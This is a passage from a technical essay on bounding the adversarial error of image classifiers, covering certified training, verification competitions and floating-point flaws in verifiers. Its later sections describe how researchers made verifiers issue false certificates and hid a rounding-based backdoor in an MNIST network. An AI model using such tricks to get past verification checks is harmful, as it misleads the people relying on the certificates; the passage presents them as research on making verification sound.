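Attacking first saves time on images that are not robust, because an incomplete verifier can never certify them and uses its full effort before leaving them undecided. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports timings for α-CROWN on 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, with and without a quick attack beforehand. The attack broke 40 percent of the images, and the average time fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. For the saving to be that large, the broken images must have been much slower to verify, at roughly 2.7 seconds each compared with 0.2 for the others. That is plausible,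 because α-CROWN can stop as soon as its bound is positive. But other results in the paper look wrong. The certified share for one fixed network rises from 18 to 78 percent as the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.08, when it should fall.

Maleki and colleagues studied a cascade of two incomplete verifiers on two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The semidefinite program alone took an average of 329 minutes per image. Running Wong and Kolter's bound first, and the semidefinite program only on the images it could not certify, reduced this average by 42 percent for one network and 82 percent for the other, exactly the shares of images that the first verifier certified. The reported times match the formula above if the first verifier's time is negligible and each remaining image takes 329 minutes. The savings may be smaller in practice if the remaining images are harder than average.

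Maleki and colleagues ran PGD separately, not as part of that cascade. It found adversarial examples for 10 percent of the images on the first network. Putting it first in the cascade would have raised the saving from 42 to about 52 percent under the same assumptions.

They also tried solving the semidefinite program in steps, leaving out some constraints at first. With further shortcuts, such as skipping steps that barely improve the bound, the time savings reached 66 and 89.5 percent. But at ε = 0.25, the version without those shortcuts took 13.5 percent longer on the first network than the full program alone, because most images failed at every step and had to go through all of them. PGD broke more than half of the images at that radius, so attacking first would have avoided much of the wasted time.

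The same idea can speed up processing of a single image. Tjeng and colleagues cut the average time for their first MNIST network from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds per image by trying interval arithmetic before linear programs.

Several tools in the 2026 verification competition use a cascade of this kind. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first samples inputs to look for an error, then tries increasingly tight relaxations, and finally runs an exact analysis where possible. Agate, another entry, instead runs its attack and verifier in parallel.

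SuperSimple, the entry without a complete last stage, found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85 percent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27 percent as many. It covered fewer benchmarks, which lowers both figures, but the gap between them is large. Methods that take little compute seem to find most of the errors that anyone can find, while the complete verifier is needed mainly to lower the upper bound.

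### When is one model shown to be better than another?

Suppose networks A and B have brackets [L_A, U_A] and [L_B, U_B] on the same test set at the same radius. A is shown to have the lower adversarial test error if its upper bound is below B's lower bound, because then

$$\mathrm{AdvErr}_A \;\le\; U_A \;<\; L_B \;\le\; \mathrm{AdvErr}_B$$

If U_A is not below L_B, the results don't show that A is better. All of A's undecided images might fail while all of B's are robust, and A's error would then be at least as high as B's. Comparing the two networks image by image doesn't help, because the outcomes of one network's undecided images don't constrain the outcomes of the other's.

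Papers often compare models by their error under the same attack or by their certified accuracy under the same verifier, and the two comparisons can contradict each other. Tjeng and colleagues tested a small and a large convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, both trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. The large network had a lower error under PGD, 19.70 percent against 22.70 percent, but a higher earlier certified bound on its error, 41.98 percent against 35.03 percent. Using a complete verifier, they then showed that the large network's adversarial error was between 24.12 and 24.19 percent and the small network's was exactly 25.79 percent, which proves that the large network has the lower adversarial error on this test set.

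Ranking networks doesn't always require narrow brackets. The network with 500 ReLUs has a bracket more than 16 points wide at ε = 0.1, but its lower bound of 14.36 percent is above the exact error of another of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, 9.74 percent, so it is the worse of the two.

Sometimes even a long computation leaves the order open. The six certifiably trained networks from the previous section, for which Ladner and colleagues report results on 10,000 test images each, form three pairs of a standard and a wider version. Treating the images that timed out as undecided gives these brackets:

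| Data set and radius | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 27.38–33.96% | 25.39–39.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.17–64.51% | 64.08–65.40% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 69.83–72.19% | 67.64–71.65% |

The brackets overlap in all three pairs, so none of the rankings is settled. In the first pair, the standard network has almost 6 points more certified accuracy, but the wider one has more undecided images (1,433 against 658). If most of those 1,433 are robust, the wider network could be better.

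The second pair is much closer to a decision. To show that the standard network is better, an evaluator would have to lower its upper bound or raise the wider network's lower bound by a total of just over 0.43 points. That would take 44 more images in total, each either certified for the standard network or broken for the wider one.

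## How wide is the bracket in practice?

The bracket is often less than five percentage points wide, and sometimes close to zero, for networks trained to be verifiable. Verifiers can usually prove little or nothing about networks trained only on adversarial images, so the bracket for those networks runs from the attack's lower bound to at or near 100 percent.

### The first brackets

One of the first useful brackets was for the slow MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues trained it against a semidefinite bound and used that bound to prove that its adversarial test error was at most 35 percent at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found errors on 14.36 percent of the test images, which left about a fifth of the images undecided.

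Gowal and colleagues published a broader comparison later that year. They attacked each network with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, then ran a mixed-integer solver for up to ten minutes per image. When the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear program, and they counted an image as an error if neither method could certify it. The table shows some of their results for networks trained with IBP and networks trained on PGD images.

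| Images and radius | Training | Error on unchanged images | PGD's lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD images | 0.59% | 1.34% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD images | 0.70% | 3.73% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD images | 15.54% | 42.01% | 100% |
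| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD images | 20.33% | 75.95% | 100% |

The 100 percent entries mean that the solver proved nothing useful in the time allowed.

The brackets for the IBP networks are 0.12 to 4.89 points wide, but the remaining uncertainty is probably smaller, because a mixed-integer solver also finds adversarial examples that PGD misses and the table counts these only in the upper bound. For small MNIST networks trained with an extension of Wong and Kolter's method, the solver ran out of time on only 3, 18 and 58 of the 10,000 images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The adversarial test error of these networks was therefore known to within 0.6 points at all three radii.

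### Networks trained to be verifiable

As of 2026, the brackets for the six networks from Ladner and colleagues in the previous section were between 1.3 and 14.3 points wide. The lower bounds assume that α,β-CROWN settled every image on which it did not time out. This is likely, because Ladner and colleagues sorted the results into three ranges of running time and a group of timeouts, with no group for other failures. If some runs did end without an answer, the lower bounds would be slightly too high, but the upper bounds would still hold.

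Counting timeouts as a share of all images makes verification look easier than it is, because images the network already misclassifies need no search. Of the images that the wider CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly, 17 percent are undecided at 2/255. The share is 8 percent for the standard network at that radius, and about 2 percent for both networks at 8/255. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks, at 1,000 seconds each, took nearly 35 days of computing time.

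All six networks come from a training method called MTL-IBP, which mixes two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The loss at an image found by PGD can't be higher than the worst-case loss, and the loss computed from IBP's bounds can't be lower. The network trains on a weighted average of the two, with weight α on IBP's loss. If the PGD loss is 0.5, IBP's is 6 and α is 0.01, the average is 0.555. This average can be higher or lower than the worst-case loss, so it isn't a bound, and a verifier has to check the network after training.

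Mixing, as in MTL-IBP, works better than training on IBP's bound alone. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) list the best published results for each method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the upper bound on adversarial test error is 44.01 percent with pure IBP training and 35.59 percent with MTL-IBP. The error on unchanged images also falls, from 32.51 to 21.18 percent.

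Two papers from 2026 improve on such mixtures with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both papers, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and learns from PGD images, which makes it accurate but almost impossible to verify.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts from CC-IBP, a method closely related to MTL-IBP that mixes the margins instead of the losses. The new method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty for the distance between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's. The table gives brackets averaged over six training runs, with the lower bound from AutoAttack and the upper bound from a complete verifier limited to 600 seconds per image.

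| Images and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.97–36.49% | 29.38–35.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.94–65.11% | 63.60–64.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 70.00–73.55% | 67.70–72.39% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 83.25–86.44% | 81.65–85.88% |

Distillation lowered both ends of the bracket in every row, although the changes at 8/255 are within the variation between runs. Because it lowered the attack's bound by more than the verifier's, all four brackets became slightly wider, so a better network can have a wider bracket.

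AD-CERT, a method by Melis and colleagues, has the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead of its hidden layer. The student gets an adversarial image and the teacher gets the unchanged one, and IBP's loss is added as before. The adversarial images are essential. A student that imitated its teacher only on unchanged CIFAR-10 images had 0.52 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48 percent.

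The teacher's probabilities also give the student a finite target for its margin. If the teacher assigns 0.6 to the correct class and 0.2 to a rival, the student should score the correct class ln 3, or about 1.1, above the rival. Ordinary training on adversarial images always rewards a larger margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, which may help explain their results.

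Comparing their brackets with those for IBP in 2018 shows how far the field has come:

| Images and radius | IBP, 2018 | AD-CERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11–2.23% | 1.45–1.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12–8.05% | 5.36–6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09–49.98% | 31.61–34.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23–67.96% | 63.31–64.16% |

In every row, the newer network's upper bound is below the older one's lower bound, so the newer network must have the lower adversarial test error. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, only about two images in 10,000 are still undecided. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound has fallen by 15 points at ε = 2/255 but by less than four at ε = 8/255.

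In the 2026 results, the brackets for CIFAR-10 are consistently narrower at 8/255 than at 2/255. One reason is that the networks trained for the larger radius misclassify over 40 percent of unchanged images, and those images need no verification. Another is probably that training for a larger radius has to rely more on IBP's bound, which produces networks that are easier to verify.

Network design also matters. SortNet, whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant, has a certified accuracy of 40.39 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its adversarial test error is therefore at most 59.61 percent, which is below AD-CERT's lower bound of 63.31 percent. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, SortNet has the higher error. It misclassifies 74.31 percent of the unchanged images, while AD-CERT's adversarial test error is at most 71.81 percent.

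The two distillation methods are harder to rank. Melis and colleagues trained both with the same software and teachers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's bracket was 31.62–34.80 percent and CC-Dist's was 30.03–40.20 percent, so CC-Dist's true error could be lower or higher than AD-CERT's. At 8/255 the brackets overlap by only 0.09 points, and settling ten more images could prove AD-CERT better. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist, which had a much higher certified accuracy at 2/255 in De Palma's own experiments.

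### Networks trained only on attacks

The teachers in these two papers were trained without certified training. Verifying them takes so long that De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images.

| Images and radius | AutoAttack's lower bound, teacher | AutoAttack's lower bound, student | Certified among the first 500, teacher | Certified among the first 500, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
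| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.74% | 29.29% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.38% | 63.20% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 65.83% | 67.70% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 74.66% | 82.13% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

The first 500 images are not always typical of the test set. On ImageNet, the verifier certified 5.6 percent of them for this student, but it certified an average of 14.12 percent of all test images across the six students trained the same way. The attack and certification columns therefore can't be combined into brackets. But the difference between teachers and students is far too large for the sample to explain.

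Melis and colleagues got the same result with their own teachers. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for each of five teachers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the images, even though one of the MNIST teachers kept 98.97 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten images per network is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that these teachers are much harder to verify than their students.

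The networks at the top of RobustBench also have wide brackets. The leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack, which gives only a lower bound on each network's error. By 2024, the leading entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had more than 70 percent accuracy under attack, so their lower bounds were below 30 percent. These networks are much larger than the teachers above and are also trained on adversarial images, so a verifier is unlikely to certify more than a few of their test images. Their brackets therefore run from a little under 30 percent to about 100 percent.

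### Low error or provable error?

On CIFAR-10 with attacks at 8/255, the adversarial test error of AD-CERT's student is between 63.31 and 64.16 percent. The teacher's error is at least 58.01 percent and could in principle be 100 percent. The teacher does better on unchanged images, with 26.45 percent error compared with the student's 46.31 percent.

The teacher is probably better under attack too. Its error could exceed the student's upper bound only if AutoAttack missed errors on more than 6.15 percent of the test images. Misses that large do occur, for instance on networks with masked gradients, but nothing suggests that this teacher's gradients are masked. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, replacing plain PGD with AutoAttack usually added only a few percentage points to the lower bound. But past experience can't guarantee the teacher's answer on any particular image. With the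 student, a user has that guarantee for 35.84 percent of the test images.

The mixing weight α, which sets how much IBP's loss counts in training, controls this trade-off. Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, and accuracy rose both on unchanged images and under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then fell steeply, so an intermediate α gave the lowest provable error. Below that value, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy widened.

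De Palma found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when increasing the weight of the distillation penalty. Accuracy on unchanged images and under attack kept improving, while certified accuracy peaked and then declined. The accuracy certified by simple verifiers such as CROWN and IBP peaked at a lower weight than the accuracy certified by the complete verifier, so a designer with a stronger verifier can give up less accuracy for provability.

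Certified training sometimes gives a provably lower error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's student has an adversarial test error of at most 6.02 percent, while its teacher misclassified 6.17 percent of the images under attack, so the student is more robust by at least 15 images in 10,000. Among the 2018 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network's upper bound of 67.96 percent was below the PGD-trained network's lower bound of 75.95 percent. Gowal and colleagues caution that this held only for the network sizes they tried. The best PGD-trained network at the time had 52.96 percent error under a weaker PGD attack, so its lower bound was far below the IBP network's error.

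Provability also depends on how a network computes its answers, and not only on what those answers are. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. It does this by turning stable ReLUs into unstable ones. As an illustration, take a ReLU whose input t always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable, so a verifier can treat its output as exactly t. Now replace it with

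$$\max\big(0,\; 2 + \max(0,\,t-2) - \max(0,\,2-t)\big)$$

This expression equals max(0, t) for every t, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the two inner ReLUs are unstable, since both switch at t = 2. At t = 2, the triangle relaxation now allows any output from 1.5 to 2.5. The new network has the same adversarial test error as the old one, but its bracket can be wider.

### Larger models

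For most networks of the size people use in practice, only the lower bound is known. Certificates exist for some larger networks, but they rarely cover a whole test set at a useful radius.

Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with a meaningful ℓ∞ certificate on ImageNet, using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, which made a complete verifier too slow, so they relied on IBP alone. At ε = 1/255, its adversarial test error was between 90.88 and 93.87 percent. That is better than the 99.9 percent of a classifier that always gives the same answer, but the network misclassified 84.04 percent of unchanged images. A PGD-trained network misclassified only 51.52 percent of unchanged images, and its adversarial test error was at least 70.03 percent, with no useful upper bound.

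CC-Dist's bracket, also at 1/255 and 64 by 64 pixels, is 81.65 to 85.88 percent. This is a clear improvement, though the two studies may not have used the same test images. CC-Dist's student networks still misclassify an average of 71.38 percent of unchanged images, so nearly all of the certified progress on ImageNet is for networks that few people would want to use.

The VGG-16 problems in the 2026 competition use full-size ImageNet pictures, but many of them allow changes to only some of the pixels, so they don't give an upper bound on adversarial test error for the usual perturbation set. Randomized smoothing can handle networks of this size, but it certifies only the smoothed classifier.

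Transformers are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks of similar size because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations. To make the competition's two small vision transformers manageable, the α,β-CROWN team limited them to three attention heads per layer. The team also replaced the standard layer normalisation, which rescales values separately for each input, with batch normalisation, which applies a fixed linear rescaling after training.

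The team then removed every CIFAR-10 test image on which PGD found an error with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a CROWN-like verifier could easily certify. From the rest, it drew 100 images at random for each network. These images are a good test of complete verifiers because both the attack and the simple verifier left them undecided. But they don't give a bracket for the whole test set, because the sample excludes the removed images. The networks misclassify 40.22 and 37.79 percent of unchanged images, so their adversarial test error is at least this high at any radius.

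Verification of language models has barely begun. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, uses text, including questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers change letters or words in each sentence, or rephrase it entirely, and a language model turns every version into a list of 30 numbers. The perturbation set for a sentence is the smallest box that contains all of its lists. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier with 128 ReLUs gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers only this classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

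Some developers of the verifier NeuralSAT have started working on language models. Their 2026 project ZonoGPT aims to develop an abstract domain for large GPT models, meaning a family of simple sets that a verifier can pass through the network, as IBP does with boxes. For the large language models in everyday use, attacks can raise the lower bound by finding failures, but there is no useful upper bound yet.

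## Can a certificate be wrong?

A certificate can be wrong if the verifier has a bug, or if its proof describes a slightly different network from the one that runs. Suppose a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of the certificates are false. It reports an upper bound of 10 percent on adversarial test error, but the 8,976 valid certificates support a bound of 10.24 percent. The true error may still be below 10 percent, because some of the uncertified images may be robust. But if a complete verifier has either certified each image or found an adversarial example for it, even one false certificate can make its supposedly exact figure too low.

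### Rounding and the order of addition

The proofs in the earlier sections treat pixels, weights and scores as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after almost every operation. Single precision, a common format for running networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only the even ones, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216.

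Suppose a network computes a margin by adding 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5. The exact sum is 0.5, so the network's answer should be correct. In single precision, the result depends on the order of addition:

| Order | Running total | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216, then −0.5 | 16,777,216 → 16,777,216 → 0 → −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 16,777,216, then −16,777,216, then 1, then −0.5 | 16,777,216 → 0 → 1 → 0.5 | 0.5 |

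Both orders are valid ways to run the same network, and software libraries use one or the other for speed. Ordinary networks rarely add such large numbers, so rounding usually changes only the last few digits of a score.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that rounding matters both when the network runs and when the verifier does its own calculations.

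### How researchers produced false certificates

Even a tiny rounding error can refute a certificate if the lowest margin is close enough to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases using MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and picked 32 certified test images for each. Their search had three steps:

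1. Darken the image until the verifier still certifies it but would reject a very slightly darker version. The lowest margin is then barely above zero.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set where the margin is lowest.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the margin when the network actually runs. Repeat up to 1,000 times without leaving the perturbation set.

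They tried this on five ways of computing a convolution, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics cards. They found an adversarial example for a certified image in 82 of the 320 cases, with at least one for each implementation. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, had the most, with 32 in its 64 cases. The darkened images were not in the test set, though, so the experiment didn't refute any certificate behind a published error rate.

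Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection, because slack usually makes their bound negative before the true margin gets this close to zero. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still misled CROWN by designing a network with a ReLU whose input can reach zero but never exceeds it in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that this unit was always off, but rounding turned it on and changed the network's prediction.

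Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, went further and made the verifier miss large regions of error. Their network takes one number between 0 and 1, and one of its units adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a very large number. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that adds the 1 earlier loses it to rounding and gets 0, so the network appears to give the same answer for every input. They ran MIPVerify with three solvers on 8,500 versions of the network. Every version had adversarial examples, but MIPVerify found none.

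A weight as large as 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of smaller weights. With 20 layers, the smaller weights average about 6.5. The disguised networks misled the verifier in every test with ω above 2⁵⁴ and in most tests at 2⁵⁴.

The same trick can hide a backdoor in an MNIST network. Zombori and colleagues used a trigger that switches on when the top-left pixel is above 0.05. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the network behaves normally on the test set. But at ε = 0.1, an adversary can set off the trigger in any image, so the true adversarial test error could be 100 percent even though the verifier gives the same upper bound as it did without the backdoor. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

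A verifier that avoids rounding errors in its own calculations can still be wrong about how the network behaves on the machine that runs it. A designer could add a ReLU that outputs max(0, −S), where S is the four-term sum in the table, and connect it to one class's score with a very large weight. In exact arithmetic S is 0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0 and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic certifies the same images as before. On a machine that adds the terms in the first order, S is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0.5 and the network predicts that class for every image.

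Murray tested whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates is enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. The certifier used exact fractions, and its developers had a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. Murray ran three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in single precision. A search found 30 false certificates for each network, but only at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

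Murray then tampered with the networks. In the MNIST network, this meant adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel the addition. The certifier's results stayed the same, but the rounding errors became about a million times larger. Accuracy on unchanged MNIST images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points.

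| Tampered network | Euclidean radius | False certificates found | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed some.

If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding should hardly affect the upper bound. If the lowest margins of 10,000 images were spread evenly between −5 and 5, the expected number between zero and one millionth would be 0.001. The risk of a wrong certificate is much greater when the network comes from someone who wants to cheat on a certification test.

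### Finding bugs when nobody knows the answer

Programming errors are probably a bigger risk for ordinary networks. They are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for an image that no attack can break and only one verifier can certify. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

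In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on errors they had planted. For each of 26 small networks, they chose ten random inputs and picked a point near the edge of each input's perturbation set. They trained the network to give wrong answers, by a small margin, at these points and correct answers at the points that PGD found. They kept a planted error only if neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found any error in its perturbation set, which left 206 of the 260. Each network also came with ten inputs without a planted error, so that developers couldn't assume every proof was false.

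Any verifier that certifies one of the 206 inputs must have a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified all ten such inputs on two networks that use average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both tools relied on the same software library, which wrongly treated neighbouring patches as always sitting exactly side by side. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug, since both gave the same wrong answer. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 inputs with planted errors, for reasons that are still unclear. PyRAT certified none, but it couldn't run the vision transformers.

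The correct answers for another benchmark, SAT ReLU, are known from how it was made. Its designer generated 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a ReLU network, much as the hardness proof does. As a result, 50 of the problems have a counterexample and the rest don't. Four tools solved all 100 problems in the 2026 competition.

The competition also includes a version of SoundnessBench, which has counterexamples hidden in some of its problems. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. SuperSimple, whose only attack is PGD, found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The best tools can now find the hidden counterexamples, so the benchmark is less useful for testing those tools' proofs.

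Ladner and colleagues counted the incorrect or unsupported results of each tool over the 3,373 problems in the main track, though not every tool attempted every problem:

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported results | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP, 661 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP, 86 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP, 54 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU, 14 |
| ACT | 10 | image classification under distribution shift, 7 |
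| SobolBox | 2 | image generation, 2 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU, 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench, 1 |

The other five tools had none. These numbers don't measure how often each tool gives a false proof, because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples.

An unsound tool can also have a low count of incorrect results. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, but SobolBox reported 204 such proofs and had only two incorrect results.

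ACT's result on the vision transformers is harder to interpret. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, reported 123. This could be real progress, or it could be a repeat of what happened to Marabou on the same benchmark in 2023. The scores don't show which, because no tool found a counterexample.

### Which counterexamples count?

When tools in the competition give contradictory answers, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on it. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the nearest error is 0.10005 away. The image is robust, so a proof of robustness is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would also have accepted the error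 as a counterexample.

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers computed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and counted the counterexample as correct only if the output also met its condition exactly. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, because programs may round differently, but the counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the verdict in borderline cases may depend on the software.

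The lower bound on adversarial test error is easier to trust, because running the deployed network once shows whether an attack succeeded. Rounding doesn't invalidate this check, since the rounded output is the network's answer. The evaluator also has to confirm that the image lies in the perturbation set, which takes little more than a subtraction per pixel. The check should use the same software and hardware as deployment, because a borderline adversarial example may work on one machine and fail on another. When Agate's bug corrupted its counterexamples, the organisers' check rejected them automatically, but a bug that produced false proofs might have gone unnoticed.

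### Remedies and their costs

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, for instance 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the effect of rounding can be much larger than the extra margin. A network's designer can make this effect almost as large as they like, as Murray did with the tampered networks.

Outward rounding is more reliable. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. For the first order in the table, this gives [16,777,216, 16,777,218] after the second term, [0, 2] after the third, and [−0.5, 1.5] at the end. The final lower limit is negative, so the verifier doesn't certify the image.

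The limits must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which depends on how the network computes each layer. A certificate for ordinary convolution may not hold for Winograd convolution or on a lower-precision chip. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover. PyRAT, for example, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its developers don't promise this for graphics cards.

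Outward rounding can also make the bounds too loose to be useful. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics cards and accounts for rounding, on five image networks in single precision. It certified almost nothing on four of them.

Solving the verification problem in exact fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but it would probably be too slow for most networks. The result would also hold only for a network run in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard know of no deep-learning library that offers this. They suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes any small error. This makes the verifier and the running network agree, but researchers have less experience training and verifying such networks for robustness.

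Murray's own solution keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set. To be certified, an image needs a margin large enough to cover both effects. The method rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors in advance recovered most of them. A proof assistant checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

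Verifiers can also produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. For the two-pixel network with the constant 0.5, the proof is the earlier split on the second ReLU with the arithmetic written out. If s₁ ≤ 0, the margin is at least 0.5. If s₁ ≥ 0, it is at least 0.5 + a − s₁ = 0.8 + ½s₂, which is never below 0.3.

A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't matter how the verifier chose the split, or whether it made rounding errors while searching. For a hard image, the proof may need hundreds of thousands of cases, which take time to write down and check.

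Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods each work with a particular verifier and can't test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Replaying such a proof would expose a faulty verifier, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

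## What does the bracket leave out?

Even if the bracket has zero width and every certificate is valid, it gives the error only for one test set, with its given labels, and one perturbation set. A user usually wants to know how often the network will fail on new images, against adversaries who may change a pixel by more than 8/255.

### From the test set to new images

Suppose the test images are independent draws from a population D, such as all the photographs that the network will receive in use. The population version of adversarial test error is the probability that the adversary can break a new draw:

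$$R(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{some } \delta \in \Delta_\varepsilon(x) \text{ gives } f(x+\delta) \neq y\,\big]$$

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy over a population too, and note that evaluators see this population only through a finite test set.

Each test image adds a 1 to the error count with probability R and a 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such values can stray from R:

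$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon) - R(\varepsilon)| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). The bracket [L, U] always contains the test-set error, so the interval [L − t, U + t] contains R with at least 95 percent confidence.

| Test images | Added at each end of the bracket |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points |

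For AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, including sampling error widens the bracket from 63.31–64.16 percent to 61.95–65.52 percent. Undecided images account for 0.85 points of the new width and sampling for 2.7. Only more labelled images, not a better verifier, can reduce the sampling part, and bringing t, the margin on each side, down to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million images.

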